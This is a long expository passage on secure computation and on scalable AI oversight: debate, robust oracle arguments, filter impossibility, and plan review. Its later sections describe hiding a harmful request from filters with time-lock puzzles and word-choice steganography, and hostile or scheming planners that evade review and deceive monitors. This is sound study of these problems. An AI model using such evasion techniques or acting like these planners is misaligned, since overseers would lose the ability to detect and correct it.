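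The bid comparison passes because the lowest bid never wins, so its row is all zeros. XOR has rows 01 and 10, and weights u and v combine them into the row (v, u). XOR fails because making this row all zeros or all ones requires weights that add up to 0 or 2, not 1. A less obvious example from their paper has rows 0001, 0011, 0110 and 1101. Weights of −1, 1, 0 and 1 give 1111, so the function is fair. For a fixed number of parties, up to half of them malicious, a function is fair exactly when every division of the parties into two equal halves gives a fair two-party function.

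### Settling for a small unfairness

For functions that fail the test, *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2010) keeps the ideal world in which both parties always get their output, but lets an observer distinguish it from the real protocol with probability up to a fixed 1/p. Katz had proposed this definition in 2007.

The partially fair protocol also uses a secret round. Before that round, party 1 receives decoys, each computed from its own input and a random input for party 2. Some decoys must equal the true answer, because party 1 may have a good idea of that answer and quit when it first appears. Each decoy equals the true answer with probability at least 1/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of inputs party 2 could have, so p|Y| rounds are enough for an error of 1/p. With 128 possible inputs and an error of 1%, the protocol needs 12,800 rounds. The completely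 fair protocol for comparing two bids, each with 128 possible values, takes only 128 steps, so partial fairness is a poor choice where complete fairness is available.

If both parties have too many possible inputs but the function has few possible outputs, a protocol can mix in random outputs as decoys and take about p² times as many rounds as there are possible outputs. Gordon and Katz also prove that some functions with very many inputs and outputs cannot be computed with an error below 1/2. The definition alone allows a privacy breach with probability 1/p, but their protocols keep the inputs fully private.

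An older approach, gradual release, lets both parties recover the output with similar amounts of computing at any point. If one quits, the other finishes by brute force. Gordon and Katz object that the protocol does not determine when an honest party should start this work, and that an attacker who can predict the decision can quit when doing so benefits it most. An attacker with faster computers also has an advantage.

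### Paying to quit

A financial penalty can discourage a party from quitting when cryptography cannot prevent quitting from doing harm. In 2014 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues, and separately Iddo Bentov and Ranjit Kumaresan, designed protocols that impose such penalties using Bitcoin. Before the coin toss, Alice locks a deposit on the public ledger. If she publishes a valid opening of her commitment before a deadline, she gets the deposit back. Otherwise it goes to Bob.

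Suppose the toss is for a prize of 1 million, and Bob tosses alone if Alice refuses to open. If Alice sees that she has lost, refusing gives her a 50% chance at the prize, worth 500,000 on average. Forfeiting a deposit above that amount makes refusal unprofitable. Unlike the penalties for covert cheating, this forfeit does not depend on the chance of detection, because everyone can see that the opening is missing.

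The deposit compensates Bob but does not give him a fair coin. An intruder who controls Alice's computer may not care about her money, and a contract may be worth more than any deposit the parties can afford. Even if Alice is honest, she loses the deposit if the ledger stalls or someone blocks her message, so that her opening is not accepted before the deadline. A longer deadline reduces this risk but locks up the money for longer.

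Some parties may not need a deposit, because they want the result themselves. In *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, Groce and Katz treat the parties as rational rather than malicious, and find that fair computation is then possible if at least one party would strictly gain from computing the function with a trusted broker. As with deposits, the weak point is that the designer has to know what the parties want.

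### Preparing for a majority that may be corrupt

A protocol that guarantees output usually depends on an honest majority for privacy too. If ten parties hold Shamir shares that any five can combine, four corrupt parties can neither read the inputs nor stop the output, but five can read everything. Protocols for a dishonest majority keep the inputs private even from nine corrupt parties, but any one of them can stop the run. A designer who doesn't know how many parties will be corrupted would like one protocol that gives full security when most are honest and security with abort otherwise.

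Yuval Ishai, Jonathan Katz, Eyal Kushilevitz, Yehuda Lindell and Erez Petrank showed that a protocol cannot, in general, guarantee both output when parties quit and privacy when parties collude. Suppose Carol submits a sealed bid today that she, Alice and Bob are supposed to open next week. If Carol disappears, guaranteed output requires Alice and Bob to open the bid without her. But then they could also collude to open it today. More generally, if any t of n parties may disappear, the other n − t must be able to open the bid, so it cannot be kept private from n − t colluders.

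Let s be the number of malicious parties against whom the protocol must still be secure with abort. The sealed bid requires

$$s+t<n$$

Ishai and colleagues constructed protocols within this limit for every function, as long as t is below n/2. With ten parties, a designer can have guaranteed output against four cheating parties and security with abort against five, or guaranteed output against two and security with abort against seven. With three parties, a protocol that guarantees output against one cheating party cannot also protect against two.

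The sealed bid has two stages, but the impossibility also covers some functions computed in a single stage. For single-stage functions, if the dishonest majority is only semi-honest, one protocol can give both full security against a malicious minority and privacy against any number of semi-honest parties. This suits a consortium whose members might all pool what they saw afterwards, but only a few of whom would disrupt the protocol.

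### Wrong answers and missing answers

Designers of replicated systems face a similar choice between what Leslie Lamport in 1977 called safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, such as two honest servers putting different updates in the same position. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, such as every deposit going through.

The size of a quorum determines the balance, because a larger quorum tolerates more liars but fewer silent servers. By the earlier quorum count, a bank with n servers can keep working while ℓ of them are silent, and keep its records consistent despite s liars, as long as

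$$s+2\ell<n$$

which matches the bound for UpRight. The table compares this with secure computation for ten participants.

| Failures that cannot stop the output | Malicious parties that secure computation withstands with abort | Lying replicas that cannot make records disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |

Replicated systems must allow for each failure twice because their network may delay messages without limit. A quorum must be able to form without the silent servers, but these may be honest and slow, and may already have voted for something else. The figures for secure computation assume a broadcast channel and a network that delivers messages within a known time limit.

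Protocols such as PBFT and HotStuff put safety first, so if a network split leaves no side with a quorum, they stop until the network recovers. Bitcoin keeps adding blocks on both sides of a split and later discards one branch, so a payment that looked settled can disappear. A bank can use both policies. It might let a disconnected cash machine pay out up to 200 per customer, because a few overdrawn accounts cost less than turning everyone away, but hold a transfer of a million until the connection returns.

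A pause is usually less harmful for replicas than for secure computation. A transaction pending before the pause is still valid afterwards, and a server that stalls learns nothing the others lack. In a coin toss or a contract signing, the party that stops may already have what it wanted, and a result that arrives eventually may come too late for the other party. A designer who combines replication with secure computation, for example by using a ledger to enforce deposits, therefore has to set deadlines that allow for the ledger's longest delays.

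## Asking whether honest behaviour has to be written down

Anyone can detect a missed deadline without knowing what the late message should have contained. Detecting a wrong message is harder, and most of the methods described so far rely on a written description of the correct one.

The 1987 compiler needs the most detailed specification of honest behaviour. Each party proves that every message it sends is the prescribed one, so the designer must supply a program that computes exactly that message. Protocols that use tags or Shamir shares need the function written as a circuit of additions and multiplications. Cut-and-choose needs a test that can decide whether an opened instance was made correctly, which for garbled circuits means comparing it with the agreed circuit.

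Replication needs much less to be written down. PBFT works with any deterministic program, because clients only compare the replicas' answers. A bank could replicate an old program that none of its staff understands. If the program reads the local clock, honest replicas may give different answers, so they first have to agree on the time. Answers are harder to compare for some kinds of work. Two honest lawyers who draft the same contract will produce different texts, so a word-by-word comparison would make one of them look faulty.

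| Technique | What the designer must supply | Written procedure needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with every message | A program for the exact next message | Yes, for every step |
| Tags and Shamir shares | The function as additions and multiplications | Yes, for the function |
| Cut-and-choose | Interchangeable instances and a decisive test | Only the test, but for garbled circuits this includes the function |
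| Replication | A deterministic program and comparable answers | No, only a comparison |

None of these techniques shows that the function or the input is correct. If the bank's program adds 10 per cent interest instead of the 1 per cent in the contract, all four replicas will turn 300 into 330. If a clerk enters a deposit of 1,000 instead of 100, all four will record 1,000. A trusted party would make the same mistakes, so they are not failures under the definitions of security.

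### When the standard is a person's judgement

Suppose a firm asks an AI model to draft a contract of 10,000 clauses, and only a lawyer can judge whether a clause is acceptable. Chen and colleagues treat such a person as an oracle. The firm can write down which questions to ask the lawyer and how to combine her answers, but not how she reaches them.

Classical interactive proofs cannot handle these questions. They let a weak verifier check a long calculation by turning it into polynomials over a finite field. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so checking a random point will almost certainly expose a false claim. For example, the AND of two bits x and y becomes the product xy, which also has a value at x = 3 and y = 7 (10 mod 11). Every logic gate has a formula like this, but the lawyer's judgement does not. She can judge a clause stored as a string of 0s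 and 1s, but not a "clause" whose first bit is 7. One could fit a polynomial to her verdicts, but computing its value at that point would generally require her verdict on every possible clause.

In complexity theory, a result relativises if it still holds when everyone can consult an oracle. Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argued in 2025 that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The institute's research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, asks for formal guarantees and impossibility results for methods of supervising more capable systems.

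### Debate between two provers

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method that relativises in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems take opposite sides in front of a human judge. A simple version for the contract goes like this:

1. Debater A claims that the whole contract is acceptable and splits this claim into ten, one for each tenth of the text.
2. Debater B picks a claim that it considers false.
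3. A splits that claim into ten again, and they continue until a single clause is left.
4. The lawyer judges that clause, and her verdict decides the debate.

With 10,000 clauses this takes four rounds, and the lawyer reads one clause. If A's original claim is false, at least one part at each level is also false, so a capable and honest B can always lead the lawyer to a bad clause. Irving and colleagues showed that debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, the same class of problems that classical interactive proofs can settle. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates for debaters with realistic computing power.

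The guarantee depends on B, because if B colludes with A or overlooks the bad clause, the lawyer sees a harmless clause and approves the contract. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, proper incentives to compete, and one truthful side. An honest party in a cryptographic protocol only has to follow its instructions, whereas an honest debater also has to find the flaw.

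### Flaws that neither side can find

Sometimes B knows that A is wrong but cannot show where. Beth Barnes described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020 with an example about prime numbers. Suppose A claims that 91 is prime and splits the claim into two parts, that no number from 2 to 5 divides it and that no number from 6 to 9 does. B picks the second range, which contains 7, a divisor of 91, and wins.

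Now suppose A makes the same claim about a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes, splitting it into 1,000 smaller claims, one for each range. B can quickly show that the number is not prime. For 91, B can compute 2<sup>90</sup> mod 91, which is 64 but would be 1 if 91 were prime. This test does not reveal a factor, however, and nobody knows a feasible way to find one for the large number. Only one of the 1,000 claims is false, and B has to guess which, though A doesn't need to know either.

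*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes B's task. Roughly, B gives each claim a probability of being true, and A has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. If 1,000 claims look alike and B expects one to be false, B can give each a probability of 99.9%. A cannot gain by disputing any of these estimates unless it can tell the false claim from the others.

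The new protocol requires stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, explain that the protocol gives no answer where this condition fails. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but does not produce false answers.

Buhl and colleagues use this protocol in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their setting is an AI company whose model does research in an offline data centre. The model works for perhaps 12 hours and returns a report, and the company then resets the data centre. The company would have to defend four claims:

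1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. Debaters who play those strategies give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit ε during use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

A model could undermine the first claim by deliberately never trying strategies that training would reward. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. The second and third claims limit only the number of errors. With 1,000 answers and ε = 1%, ten may be wrong, and a hostile model could make those errors on the ten most important questions. The argument therefore suits only settings where a few bad answers do little damage. Debate has helped judges in experiments where the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not in other set-ups. Buhl and colleagues concluded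 in 2025 that a strong safety case of this kind was not yet possible.

### One prover and a robust procedure

Chen and colleagues want to do without the second debater. They start from a proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that no single-prover protocol can make checking much less work than the original calculation for every calculation with an oracle, even against provers with limited computing power. For example, suppose the contract passes only if all 10,000 clauses are acceptable, and one is not. A dishonest prover can misreport the lawyer's verdict on that clause and do everything else correctly. If the verifier asks the lawyer about 200 clauses chosen at random, it finds the lie only 2% of the time.

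This is why Chen and colleagues assume, as mentioned earlier, that changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. They call such a calculation ε-robust. Their argument system then works as follows:

1. The AI goes through the written procedure, records every question and answer, and commits to the record with a single hash.
2. It proves with Kilian's argument that this record leads to the result "accept".
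3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the AI opens them.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

With ε = 1/100 and 10,000 questions, a record that falsely leads to "accept" must contain more than 100 wrong answers. If the verifier asks 200 questions, the chance that it misses every wrong answer is at most 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. Reducing this to 1% takes 459 questions, and reducing it to 2<sup>-40</sup> takes 2,759. The verifier would need to ask the same number of questions if the procedure had a million.

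The table compares the four protocols. The counts for the two proofs leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Protocol | Questions to the oracle | For ε = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof, questions independent of earlier answers | 1/ε | 100 |
| Proof, d levels of dependent questions | d/ε | 1,000 if d = 10 |
| Argument | 2/ε | 200 |
| Argument, oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | 1 |

The last protocol does not need a robust calculation. It suits a database that someone has encoded as a polynomial, but not a lawyer.

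Robustness is a strict requirement. Chen and colleagues suggest creating it through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This does not help when a wrong answer on any one clause can change the result. With three lawyers per clause, two wrong answers out of 30,000 can still change it. With more lawyers, the share of wrong answers needed falls towards 1/20,000, because a bare majority on one clause is enough. The verifier would then need about 40,000 questions, compared with 10,000 to ask about each clause once. Redundancy works better when the result depends on many answers together, such as whether most clauses are clearly written, provided the count is not close to the threshold. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust, and they have not tested their protocols experimentally. The verifier also needs a description of the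 procedure, though not of the oracle.

The verifier may also reject an honest AI that predicts the lawyer's answers instead of asking her. Even if 99.5% of the AI's predictions are right, a check of 200 answers will find at least one mismatch 63% of the time, and one mismatch is enough for the verifier to reject.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) allows for such disagreement, but only when checking statistics about a model. Suppose a model's owner claims that 2% of its answers are harmful, and an auditor wants to detect a true rate of 12% or more. Ignoring constant factors, the auditor needs 100 judgements without the owner's help, and ten with it if they always agree on what is harmful. If they disagree on 3% of answers, the auditor needs about 63. At 5% the protocol no longer gives a guarantee, because it requires the gap between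 the two rates, here ten percentage points, to be more than twice the average disagreement.

### Letting the oracle sign its answers

Signatures can make the robustness condition unnecessary. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) have the oracle sign each question together with its answer. The prover then shows that its record contains only signed answers and leads to the claimed result. Changing an answer would require forging a signature, so the verifier does not have to query the oracle.

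But the lawyer would have to judge and sign all 10,000 clauses, because the AI can no longer predict her answers. Signatures save work for the auditors who check the result later, but not for her. They are more useful when the answers come from a database or a laboratory that can sign them automatically. Everyone must also trust the signer to sign only genuine answers.

Goldwasser and Kalai also adapt the robust method to calculations that continue over time. The prover keeps one short proof and updates it after each step, while the verifier holds a secret key that hides which answers it will check. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that no deterministic check that anyone can predict can work for all robust calculations while using both short public parameters and few questions, because a prover could prepare the answers it knows the verifier will check. Cut-and-choose has to keep its choice of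 circuits hidden for the same reason.

Oracles also make it harder to check work without revealing private data. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) give the example of a company that wants to prove that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. A partner who repeats a test has to submit the molecule, and so learns its structure. They prove that some calculations with an oracle have no zero-knowledge protocol, even if the prover and the verifier may work much longer than the calculation takes, and that debate has the same limit. If the oracle signs its answers, zero-knowledge checking becomes possible for every such calculation, under standard assumptions.

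### Filtering a stronger model from outside

All these methods need the AI to produce a proof or argue its case. A filter needs no such cooperation, because it reads the model's inputs or outputs and blocks those that look harmful. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no efficient filter can protect against some models. Their attack on input filters uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes a fixed amount of computing to solve:

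1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request with its solution.
2. It writes an innocent-looking prompt and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in choices that an innocent writer would make at random. For example, "please" might stand for 0 and "kindly" for 1.
3. The model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the wording looks like that of any other prompt.

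One such puzzle is to square a number repeatedly. Starting from 2 and squaring five times mod 33 gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. An attacker who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can instead compute 2<sup>12</sup> mod 33, which is also 4. If the puzzle uses a number too large to factor and requires a billion squarings, an attacker who knows the factors needs only a few thousand multiplications. As far as anyone knows, everybody else must do the squarings one after another, however many computers they have.

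The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide one, and that the filter is much faster than the model. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the filter's speed doesn't matter and a weaker cryptographic assumption is enough. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived. They prove that some models defeat every such filter, but they don't prove that existing models do. Still, a designer who cannot inspect a model has no easy way to rule out that it would defeat them.

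In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) prove under cryptographic assumptions that, for some tasks, a defence that does additional computing after seeing an input can be stronger than any fixed model. But Ball and colleagues ask who would ensure that a filter as powerful as the model was itself safe.

Ball and colleagues' result for output filters holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For every model there is another whose outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's, but which are harmful according to some measure of harm. The proof constructs this measure to fit the hidden messages, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. Their conclusion that external filters cannot make AI safe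 therefore goes further than the theorem.

### Enforcing the part that can be written down

A company may be unable to define a good plan but still know that no plan may spend more than 10,000, pay anyone outside an approved list or delete the backups. Budgets, permissions and forbidden effects like these are a partial specification. A short program between the AI and the company's bank account can check every payment order against the budget and the approved list.

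The attacks of Ball and colleagues don't defeat this program, because it only compares an amount with a limit, and a message hidden in the wording cannot turn a payment of 40 into one of 4,000. Because the program is short and deterministic, the company can also apply the earlier techniques to it. If the program runs on four PBFT replicas and the bank requires two matching approvals, one corrupted server cannot release a payment.

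The rules have to cover combinations of actions. A limit of 1,000 per payment would still allow 100 payments of 999, so the program has to keep a running total. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce safety but not liveness. Such a monitor can block a forbidden payment but cannot make the AI pay a bill on time, and an AI that does nothing breaks none of the monitor's rules.

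A ban on leaking secrets is much harder to enforce than a budget. Whether a message leaks a secret depends on what the AI would have written if the secret had been different, and the monitor sees only what it did write. A report with 128 choices between "please" and "kindly" could carry a 128-bit key past a filter. The company can reduce this risk by restricting what the AI may send. For example, the content of a yes-or-no message reveals at most one bit.

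An AI can also do harm without breaking any rule, for example by choosing the approved supplier with the least safe parts. The rules cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. Cryptographers had the same problem with lists of security properties and replaced them with the ideal world, in which a trusted party computes a given function. The company can't do the same, because nobody can write down a function that computes a good plan. It should therefore set the budget at an amount it could afford to lose entirely.

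## Reviewing plans from a mistaken or a hostile AI planner

A budget limits the damage a plan can do, but somebody still has to decide whether to approve the plan. Suppose the bank asks an AI model to plan how to move its accounts to new servers. The model proposes 100 steps, and a reviewer at the bank reads some of them before anything runs. A fallible planner makes mistakes that don't depend on how the plan is reviewed. It might name the wrong server in one step and forget a permission in another. A hostile planner pursues a goal the bank would not allow, and it puts its flaw where review is weakest. For example, it might schedule the backups for deletion one step before the test that needs them.

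The hostile planner corresponds to a malicious party in cryptography, but the fallible planner has no such close counterpart. Like a semi-honest party, it does not sabotage the work. However, a semi-honest party makes no errors and endangers only other people's secrets, while a fallible planner gets instructions wrong and may have no interest in secrets. It is therefore closer to a server with a bad memory chip, and a proof of security against semi-honest parties does not cover its mistakes.

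*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias² and variance. Suppose the bank requests the same plan 100 times. If every version deletes the backups too early, the error is bias, which the paper compares to systematic pursuit of a wrong goal. If each version contains a different mistake, the error is variance, which the paper compares to industrial accidents. In the paper's synthetic test, variance became the larger part of the error as models grew. This split can't identify a hostile planner, though, because an honest misreading of the bank's instructions would also recur every time, and a hostile planner could put a different flaw in each version.

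A planner can also find a reviewer's blind spot without hostile intent. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested planners that search for good actions with a world model, a learned program that predicts what each action will do. The test ran the planner's current plan after every round of search. Some planners found a plan that worked, then replaced it with one that the world model rated higher but that failed. The paper says this happened often enough in seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner that those combinations need repair. In the other six, the planner ended with a failing plan on at most 8% of the problems it had solved during the search. If the bank generates thousands of plans and keeps the one its reviewers rate highest, it may likewise select a plan that they rate highly by mistake.

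### Ten checks on a hundred steps

Suppose the reviewer checks ten of the 100 steps at random and recognises any error she reads. If the plan contains ten scattered errors, she notices at least one with probability

$$1-\binom{90}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}\approx 0.67$$

Her sample includes a single fatal flaw only 10% of the time. The last column of the table covers a flaw she can recognise only if she reads both of two particular steps, such as one that moves the backups to a temporary folder and another that empties that folder.

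| Steps checked | Notices at least one of ten errors | Finds a single flaw | Reads both halves of a two-step flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 36 | 99% | 36% | 13% |
| 99 | 100% | 99% | 98% |

A reviewer needs 99 checks to have a 99% chance of catching the single flaw, so they might as well read the whole plan. With the ten scattered errors, 36 checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one. Ten checks find only one of them on average, but the reviewer needs only one to send the plan back.

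As in cut-and-choose, the reviewer never finds the flaw if the planner can predict which steps she will check, for example because she always reads the opening steps or the ones that move the most money. The bank should therefore choose the steps at random after the plan is final. If only five steps could cause irreversible damage and the reviewer can tell which five, it is better for her to check all of them, though this doesn't help if the planner has spread the damage over steps that look harmless.

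The same ten checks have a 67% or a 10% chance of finding a fault, depending on the planner, so a claim about review means little unless it specifies the kind of planner. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises a Google DeepMind safety case for not specifying this. The company assumed that people would oversee its AI systems at least as well as they oversee human employees. The paper objects that nobody had demonstrated this, that review capacity is unlikely to keep up with the volume of AI output, and that people look less closely as they come to trust a system. AI systems may also write the monitoring software that later oversees them.

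*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) removes the same assumption from a safety case that had inherited it. It replaces the original claim with the claim that the checks detect a stated number of attempts by a stated kind of adversary, with few enough false alarms that developers can work with the checks. A test can show that the new claim is wrong, which was not possible with the original.

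### A reviewer who makes mistakes

The percentages above assume that the reviewer never misreads a step. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person questions a language model about a fixed claim and checks the details it supplies. The protocols with oracles described earlier treat the person's judgement as correct by definition, but here the person can be wrong. The guarantees depend on three numbers for each check:

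- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

A false claim then passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1-c(1-q)$$

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of approving a false claim, and rejects if time runs out first.

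This works like a bet with a starting stake of 1. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the stake by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20, the threshold for δ = 5%, is therefore at most 1/20. This means a false claim is accepted at most 5% of the time, however the model chooses or adapts its answers. A true claim that needs K checks is accepted with probability at least (ac)<sup>K</sup> if a and c stay constant.

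More checks therefore stop more false claims but also reject more true ones. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, q is 20%, the model always answers adequately, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each check. The aim is to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. Any fixed number of checks from two to 11 meets both targets. One check doesn't stop enough false claims, and with 12 the bounds no longer guarantee that enough true claims pass.

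The numbers are far worse for a conference schedule. A model presents a schedule for ten sessions as free of conflicts, which means that it meets 100 separate requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. For each check, the organiser picks one requirement at random and compares it with the records, getting the right result 90% of the time. A single conflict gives a q̄ of 0.991, so δ = 5% takes 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance that a sound schedule passes them all and is accepted is 0.9<sup>332</sup>, or less than one in a quadrillion. An organiser with time for only 20 checks cannot reach the threshold and rejects every schedule. If only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up on the model's answers, the number of passed checks required rises to 1,663.

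A 100-step plan with one fatal flaw gives the same figures. The number of checks exceeds 100 because independent draws can repeat a step. A reviewer who made no mistakes could find out whether the plan has a flaw by reading all 100 steps once. If the bank could assume that every bad plan has at least ten errors, 32 passed checks would be enough. At 90% reliability, though, a sound plan would still be guaranteed only a 3% chance of passing them all. At 99% reliability, 29 checks are enough and the guaranteed chance rises to 75%.

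A better kind of check can help more than extra checks. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, the reviewer can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time, even if only one entry is wrong. For 20 × 20 matrices, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who makes five such checks accepts at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91% of true ones. The same reviewer could accept up to 6.2% of false claims by doing one complete multiplication, because it is harder to carry out. This comparison uses assumed reliability figures. The method also depends on algebra that a plan for moving bank accounts lacks, so a wrong step in such a plan shows up only when somebody checks that step.

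### What the simulations measured

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second language model plays the reviewer. The prover gives an answer and defends it, and the reviewer can accept, reject or challenge it. The simulations used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder still. The table shows how often the reviewer accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

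| Questions | Prover and reviewer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
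| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku's approval was a useful sign that Sonnet was right, but it was not a useful sign on the harder questions, possibly because Haiku challenged only what it partly understood. This is worrying for plan review, since people most need help reviewing plans they could not have written themselves.

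In another test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet had the right answer but was told to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences. It accepted 9.1% when Sonnet was also told to keep up a convincing defence and that the reviewer was a smaller model, but the difference could be chance. We can learn little from two sets of instructions about a model that devises its own strategy, and this test didn't use the harder questions.

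The simulations don't test the theorems, because no people took part and the reviewing models followed neither prescribed checks nor the scoring rule. Every guarantee depends on how reliably people carry out such checks, which is still unknown.

### Exposure, refusal and changes after deployment

By the deterrence formula for covert adversaries, a 10% chance of detection deters a planner only if its loss from exposure would be more than nine times its gain from an undetected flaw. The threat has no effect on a fallible planner, which doesn't choose its errors. To deter a hostile one, the bank has to guess what the model values. The bank can retrain or delete the model, but a model that expects to be replaced next month anyway has little to lose. Unlike a bad garbled circuit, which proves cheating, a bad step in a plan may be an honest mistake. If the bank excuses mistakes, a hostile planner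 can escape the penalty by making its flaw look like one.

Refusing a plan corresponds to aborting a protocol. It usually does less harm, because a planner whose plan never runs has gained little, while a party that quits a protocol may already have its output. But a refusal can show the planner what the reviewer notices, and the planner can try again. Suppose a review catches 90% of fatal flaws and refusal has no other consequence. A planner that hides a new flaw in each version then has a 90% chance of getting one through within 22 attempts. Zhang and colleagues' error bound covers one review of a fixed claim, not repeated revision. Refusal also does harm if the old servers are failing, so the bank needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the planner.

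Tests before deployment are much better at detecting random errors than hostile behaviour. If a fallible planner produces 1,000 sound plans in realistic tests, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of its plans are bad. A hostile planner could produce sound plans in all 1,000 tests and wait until after deployment to produce bad ones. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, expects a highly capable misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, to hold back in this way until it has internet access.

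Waiting resembles adaptive corruption, but a limit on the number of corrupted parties doesn't help when there is only one planner. Behaviour can also change without deception. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* distinguishes faking from the risk that an AI will apply its motives badly in unfamiliar situations. Random checks therefore have to continue after deployment, when people are inclined to relax them.

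The planner may also have far more computing power than the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues' bound on false claims still holds in this case, because computing power can't change the records the organiser checks a schedule against. But the person must also remain reliable, even if the model gives accurate answers in a form that people easily misread. In Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), an AI understands the world better than the people who judge its plans from predicted camera images. It finds a plan that covertly gathers resources and tampers with the cameras so that the images look excellent. A reviewer could read every step of such a plan and find nothing wrong.

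The bank can still limit the effects of the planner's advice. *Friend or Foe* (2025) analyses a designer who gives an AI a yes-or-no marker for each patient, without knowing how the marker relates to the need for treatment. If 5% of patients have the marker and 20% need treatment, the AI can cause at most 5% to receive it. These patients need treatment if the AI is aligned and don't if it is misaligned. A designer who worries more about the worst case should choose a rarer marker, which also reduces the benefit from an aligned AI. The limit can fail when more than a third of patients need treatment, because a false report from the AI may then persuade the designer to treat everyone without the marker.

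### Reasons to assume the worst

Shlegeris argues that people confuse several different reasons for worst-case assumptions:

1. **Something is working against you.** If ten people search a hostile AI's proposals for hidden traps, the AI will probably find a trap they miss. It doesn't help that most possible actions are harmless, because the AI isn't choosing at random.
2. **Most of the possibilities are bad.** Here the odds matter. If half of the models that training might produce were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be 50%.
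3. **A solution to the worst case also covers milder ones.** Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is usually false.
4. **Effort may count most in bad cases.** If the chance of success follows a logistic curve, a little progress changes it about 25 times as much at 50% as at 99%. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore work on cases that are worse than expected.
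5. **Many unlikely failures add up.** With 100 independent risks of 1% each, at least one occurs 63% of the time.

These reasons lead to different answers to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. A reviewer who faces a hostile planner can reply that the planner is looking for far-fetched flaws. Someone who thinks most possible models are bad has to argue about what proportion of them are bad. A cryptographer can agree that the scenario is unlikely and still want a solution that covers it.

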